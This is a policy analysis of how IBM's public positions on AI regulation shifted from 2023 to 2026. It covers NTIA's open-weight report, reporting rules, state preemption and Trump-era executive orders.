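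Based on the evidence available in 2024, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons did not meet the second condition. NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with such tasks than information already on the internet. It thought this could change, especially with models trained on specialised data or much better at reasoning through several steps. It found the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear and thought phishing might be the largest near-term concern.

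The test protects open models from rules based on dangers that closed models share. But each new model could be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so that every release passes while the total danger grows. NTIA anticipated part of this problem, writing that the existence of unsafe systems did not make it wise to release another.

NTIA also acknowledged that proof a model was too dangerous to publish might come too late, because most research examined models that developers had already released. As an early warning, the agency suggested watching the leading closed models, because open models would probably match them "within months or years".

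### NTIA's conclusion and IBM's response

NTIA concluded that the evidence was "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would "never be appropriate in the future". It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act on them.

Monitoring meant supporting safety research, setting thresholds for concern and measuring how quickly open models caught up with closed ones. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures. NTIA also recommended that the government encourage standards and, "if appropriate", require audits and disclosures from developers of both open and closed models. IBM had not asked for mandatory outside audits.

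Gil welcomed the report on IBM's behalf. In the statement quoted by Axios, he called community-built technology "the best way to grow AI responsibly and mitigate potential misuse". He also wanted the government to invest faster in adopting open-source AI. His claim about community-built technology went well beyond NTIA's findings. The agency had found that open weights could help both attackers and defenders, and it could not yet measure the difference with confidence. Its advice supported no more than allowing open models for the time being.

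The AI Alliance followed NTIA's report more closely. In its statement, it quoted both the advice not to restrict open weights "at this time" and the advice to monitor them. It praised NTIA's account of the benefits to science and small businesses, and named IBM's Granite among its examples of open foundation models. It did not discuss the removal of safeguards, the impossibility of recalling weights, or the possible audits. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, emphasized the risks more when he presented the report, noting that it called for "more active monitoring".

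### The argument after Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic said that its closed model Claude Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at a level few human experts could match. This was an early warning of the kind NTIA had described. Anthropic gave limited access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme so that defenders could use it first. By NTIA's reasoning, open models with similar abilities were likely to follow, so the 2024 uncertainty about cyberattacks is a poor guide to the risk in 2026.

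IBM's software chief, Rob Thomas, thought Mythos strengthened the case for openness. In *Open Source, After Mythos*, Thomas (2026) argued that the more critical a technology became, the more important it was for outsiders to inspect it. He was wary of letting only a few companies understand such models. He accepted that open source "does not eliminate risk" but said it changed how people managed that risk. His position was more careful than Gil's 2024 statement.

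Thomas has a point about defence, since a model that finds vulnerabilities can help people repair them. But limited access gives defenders time to make repairs before attackers have the same tool, and publishing the weights immediately would not. Outside researchers could inspect a powerful model under controlled access, which would provide some of the scrutiny Thomas wanted without an irreversible release.

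He also wrote that as basic models became common property, commercial value would shift to implementation, reliability and trust, which are close to what IBM sells.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reports that IBM backed an open letter against a ban in July 2026, after a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit open models. Nvidia and Meta backed it too, as did Microsoft, which Padilla had accused in 2023 of stirring up fears. According to SiliconANGLE, the letter argued that open models support innovation, competition, customers' control and national sovereignty. Those are reasons to value open models, but a government can't use them to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish.

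### The proposal for quarterly reports

In 2024 the government also sought a way to learn about dangerous models before their release. On 26 January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to developers of potential dual-use models. On 11 September, it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) making the reporting duty in section 4.2 of the order a regular requirement.

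Companies whose models or computing clusters met the department's technical conditions would report every quarter on that quarter's activities and their plans for the next six months. They would also report any red-team tests of whether a model could copy itself or help people make biological weapons or find software vulnerabilities. A company that no longer met the conditions would still have to file seven quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed.

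These reports could have supplied some of the evidence that NTIA lacked. Officials would have heard about a large model while its developer was planning or training it and could still keep the weights private.

The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, so it justified the rule by the needs of the defence industry. It argued that the government had to know which models were available, reliable and secure enough for military suppliers to use. It cited an IBM report as evidence that companies were using AI to detect and respond to cyberattacks faster.

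The bureau also promised to keep everything companies submitted confidential under the Act's protections, as Krishna had asked in December 2023.

The bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024. It is unclear whether IBM sent one. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule before Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

Padilla told Axios in August 2024, after announcing his retirement, that if the government changed, IBM would have to make its points to different people, "but the points won't be much different".

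## IBM's position after the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revoking order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", cancelled a long list of Biden's measures, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. IBM does not appear to have commented publicly on the revocation. Its silence is not evidence of approval, since a company that sells to the government has reason to keep quiet on a new president's first day. IBM set out its views less than six weeks later, when the administration asked for advice.

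### What ended and what survived

The revocation ended the duty to report on large models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the requirement to submit safety test results ended on 20 January, along with any rules still being written. Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* confirms that the Commerce Department had not finalized its proposal for regular reports.

Agencies had already finished much of their other work under the order. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that the completed reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The NTIA report on open-weight models was one of these reports. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was older than Biden's order and did not depend on it.

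Trump signed a replacement order on 23 January. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reported that he wanted AI "free from ideological bias". He also ordered officials, including his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to lead an immediate review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order (DLA Piper, *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation*, 2025), so the surviving work was safe only until it was reviewed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, called the new order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy (IBJ, *Trump signs executive order on developing AI ‘free from ideological bias’*). That strategy was to be an AI Action Plan, and the government invited public comment on its contents.

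### IBM's advice to the new administration

Montgomery signed IBM's answer, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which is dated 28 February. She wrote that a "permissive regulatory regime" would bring innovation and prosperity. IBM asked the administration to speed up the adoption of American open-source AI, promote it abroad, take a risk-based approach to regulation and use more AI in government. The answer did not mention the order Trump had revoked.

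IBM still wanted official definitions of high-risk and prohibited uses of AI, and separate duties for developers and deployers. But it now wanted impact assessments to be voluntary, and it opposed mandatory audits of AI systems by outside bodies.

IBM also narrowed its proposed scope for new rules. It wanted policymakers to concentrate on "consequential decisions", which have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and to act only where existing statutes left a gap. Discrimination law already covers hiring, so the hiring system that Montgomery used as an example in 2023 might face few new duties apart from disclosure.

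IBM relied on work done under Biden for its position on open models. It said NTIA had concluded that the "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights". IBM did not mention that NTIA's advice held only for the time being, or that NTIA had also said the government should monitor the risks. The AI Alliance had included both qualifications in 2024.

IBM cited a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that leading models gave people planning a biological attack no advantage over internet searches. This was useful evidence about the models RAND tested, but it could not show whether more capable ones would give an advantage. IBM also pointed to "self-destructing models", a technique meant to make a published model harder to adapt for harmful purposes, but gave no figures on how well it works.

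IBM called any conclusions about how best to manage the risks of open weights "necessarily premature", but it still asked the government to apply export controls to hardware rather than model weights. As one option, it suggested limiting how many graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, a country could run in parallel in one data centre or region. Such a limit would apply regardless of how the chips were used, so IBM was willing to depart from use-based regulation when the alternative was restricting open models.

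Krishna later complained about the hardware controls too. At a White House roundtable on AI exports after the Action Plan came out, he told Trump that semiconductor controls were blocking sales of whole computer systems that contained the chips. The American Bazaar quotes him saying "lower barriers would be very, very helpful". He still accepted some guardrails, so his complaint does not contradict the filing, but IBM evidently favored hardware controls less when they affected its own exports.

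### The three positions compared

The table compares this advice with the 2020 policy paper, Montgomery's Senate testimony of May 2023, and her written answers from the following month.

| Subject | January 2020 | May and June 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Companies assess every system, in detail if the use is high-risk | Required by law for high-risk uses | Voluntary, for high-risk uses |
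| Outside audits | Companies keep their assessments available for audit | Not requested; companies assess themselves | The law should not require them |
| Disclosure | The purpose of a system, but not its source code | Use of AI, plus technical information about models and their training data | Use of AI and the datasets used in training |
| Developer liability | Possible protection for firms that certify they follow standards | Existing law is mostly enough; liability should depend on reasonable care | Not mentioned |
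| Open models | Not among the main proposals | Not among the main proposals | Active support, and no export controls on weights |
| State law | Not among the main proposals | Federal rules should displace state laws on similar concerns | Congress should preempt state AI laws as a near-term priority |

The 2025 filing does not contain the word "liability". Krishna had made liability central to his case in October 2023, when he offered it as an alternative to licensing. By February 2025 the White House was not considering licences, so IBM no longer needed an alternative. The omission suggests that IBM had valued liability partly as an argument against licensing, but it does not show that the company had changed its mind about liability.

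### Substance or emphasis?

Some of the differences are clearly matters of presentation. IBM adopted the administration's language, including Trump's phrase "Golden Age". It based its proposals for government AI on a 2019 memo by Russell Vought, who ran the White House budget office in both of Trump's terms. Its request for preemption repeated one that Montgomery had made in her written answers to senators.

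IBM's position on impact assessments changed in substance. Its 2023 proposal would have legally required a company selling a high-risk system to assess it, while its 2025 proposal would have let the company decide not to. IBM was asking for legislation both times, so the change was not a result of an action plan being a weaker instrument than a law.

This also changed what preemption would do. Suppose a state requires employers to check hiring software for bias before they use it. Montgomery's 2023 proposals would have had Congress replace that requirement with a federal one, while the 2025 proposals would have Congress remove it and let employers decide whether to check. Discrimination law would still apply, but rejected applicants would usually have to find out about the bias before the law could help them.

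IBM recommended that impact assessments be voluntary. This was arguably realistic, since Trump had just cancelled an order on AI safety and a request for more compulsory rules would probably have failed. But IBM could have said nothing about impact assessments, just as it said nothing about liability.

Alternatively, IBM's 2023 position may have been the exception, in which case the company had since moved part of the way back to its original position. In 2023 Montgomery was addressing senators who wanted to regulate, whereas the 2020 paper had relied heavily on voluntary standards. The evidence does not show which position IBM privately preferred, but its public request to lawmakers had become weaker.

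Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told IAPP in January 2025 that the industry had long argued that companies could adopt many governance principles voluntarily. He said the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment to see if this is true".

### The Action Plan and IBM's testimony

The administration published its Action Plan in July 2025. In a statement included in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Krishna called it "bold and timely" and praised its support for open innovation and its "supportive regulatory environment". When he welcomed Biden's order in 2023, he had also asked Congress for firm guardrails, but his published statement on the plan contained no such request. Anthropic, in the same collection, praised the plan but also asked for "appropriate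 attention to catastrophic risks".

IBM had good reason to be pleased with the plan, which let developers decide whether to release model weights and said that the government should "create a supportive environment for open models". David Cox, IBM Research's vice president for AI models, quoted that passage to a Senate Banking subcommittee on 30 July.

Cox (2025), in *Testimony of David Cox*, again argued for precision regulation, using an example from finance. He said a model that summarises company filings for investors should face different rules from one that trades without human involvement, even if the underlying technology is the same. He asked lawmakers to rely on regulators' existing powers where possible and to fit any new rules to each organisation's role. He also wanted transparency about a model's training data, the decisions it had influenced and its safeguards. He did not discuss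 preemption or liability.

Cox told the senators that one of the biggest risks was that companies would adopt AI too slowly. He went further in his statement to a House subcommittee on 18 September, *Testimony of Dr. David Cox* (2025), suggesting that underuse was "perhaps the most consequential risk". That may be a reasonable judgement about banks that use AI to summarise documents or look for fraud, but he did not compare the harm from underuse with the harm from misuse.

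His transparency proposal also changed slightly between the two hearings. In September he wanted regulators, as well as businesses, to be able to get answers about a model. His list of questions no longer included what data the developer had trained it on, though he still complained elsewhere in the testimony about developers' secrecy over training data.

### State laws

Two attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI failed in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Congress later declined to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

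In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), an interview published on 31 October, Krishna said that IBM wanted federal legislation and that he was "actually sorry" Senator Ted Cruz's effort to pass the moratorium "got stomped on". But a moratorium differs from the preemption IBM had requested in 2023, because it can block state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

Axios then asked which AI regulations the federal government should impose. Krishna named none, and said that laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance could already catch people who deliberately misused AI. Those laws are well suited to fraud committed with a chatbot, but they are less useful against a bank or employer whose system discriminates by accident, which was the kind of harm that IBM's impact assessments were meant to find.

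IBM's case for a single national rule is still reasonable. A company that sells the same hiring software in 50 states could face 50 definitions of high risk, which would be harder for a small vendor to manage than for IBM. The objection is that state laws may be the only AI-specific protection people have while Congress decides, so preempting them is much easier to defend when a federal standard replaces them.

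On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an order that targeted state AI regulation and threatened to use federal funding to pressure states, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). The White House released a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 covering areas such as child safety, workforce development and energy. Three days later, IBM called the framework "a significant step, and an important one" in a post listed in its *Artificial intelligence news*.

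A draft federal bill in June offered a more limited version of preemption that would suspend state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If courts read "development" narrowly, states could still regulate how employers and banks use AI, and IBM would still face much of the patchwork of state laws it had complained about. The argument over preemption was unresolved in early December 2026, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on a debate between a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate.

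### The "Goldilocks" argument

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. It created a voluntary process for the government to review advanced models for national security risks before their release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) explains that developers would give the government up to 30 days to assess a model.

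Krishna applauded the order the same day. His short post, *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026), focused on cybersecurity and protecting open-source software, and did not mention the review of models before release. When he welcomed Biden's order, he had also left out the reporting duty. He also referred to IBM's own work on securing open-source software. Five days earlier, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat had announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion commitment to help businesses secure the open-source software they use.

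IBM's CEO, Arvind Krishna, discussed national security reviews of AI models in interviews. In FOX Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, published before Trump signed the order, he argued that too much regulation would be "terrible" but that too little could also lead to bad results. He said banking, healthcare and telecoms regulators already oversaw AI by regulating what companies used it for. He accepted national security reviews if officials reached a judgement within "a few days or a few weeks", but said a "bloated bureaucracy" would make it harder for the United States to win the AI race.

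Krishna's examples support precision regulation better than they support these reviews. A banking regulator examines a particular use, such as payments, while a pre-release review examines a model before anyone has put it to use. Krishna seems to have accepted the exception because the reviews would be quick. Quick reviews would address part of his 2023 objection to licensing, the cost to smaller companies, but it is unclear whether a few weeks is long enough to find a dangerous ability in a new model.

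The day after the signing, Krishna told Axios the order had hit the "Goldilocks spot". In CEOInterviews' extract *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*, he said it was "really hard to say no" to a president and called the process "not quite voluntary". He said federal purchasing budgets had "a lot of teeth" because the government could refuse to buy from a company that did not take part.

In 2023 he had praised the government's purchasing power as a way to set standards for trustworthy AI. He now described it as a way to enforce a nominally voluntary rule. The threat of losing sales would be serious for IBM, Microsoft and other companies with large federal contracts, but it would have little effect on a foreign developer or on a group that publishes its model for free and sells nothing to the government, even though such a group's mistakes would be the hardest to undo.

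If federal purchasing influences developers as much as Krishna believes, the process starts to resemble the licensing he opposed, at least for companies that depend on federal customers. The main differences are that a developer can still legally release a model without approval and that the government has limited time to examine it. Krishna accepted both this process and Biden's reporting requirement, neither of which was likely to apply to IBM's own models.

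### IBM's other dealings with the administration

By 2026, IBM had more at stake in its relations with the White House than AI rules. It had signed a memorandum to support the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for using AI in scientific research, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*. CEOInterviews reports that the administration was investing $1 billion in a quantum chip factory that IBM planned to build in Albany. On 22 June, Krishna attended the launch of Trump's quantum strategy at the White House, according to IANS's *IBM’s Arvind Krishna hails US quantum drive* (2026). These ties gave him a strong reason to avoid public disagreement, though they don't prove that his praise for the June order was insincere.

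IBM also became more dependent on other companies' large models. It joined OpenAI's cyber defence programme in June and announced a wider partnership with OpenAI in August. A long government review of a new OpenAI model could therefore delay services that IBM sells, even if officials did not examine its own Granite models.

In late September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) says the reviews will be both internal and external. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as attending the White House meeting, but not IBM.

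The accord did not conflict with IBM's February 2025 advice, which opposed outside audits only if they were mandatory. But Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding. If it did and extended the rules beyond the largest developers, IBM would face the mandatory audits it had asked the administration to avoid.
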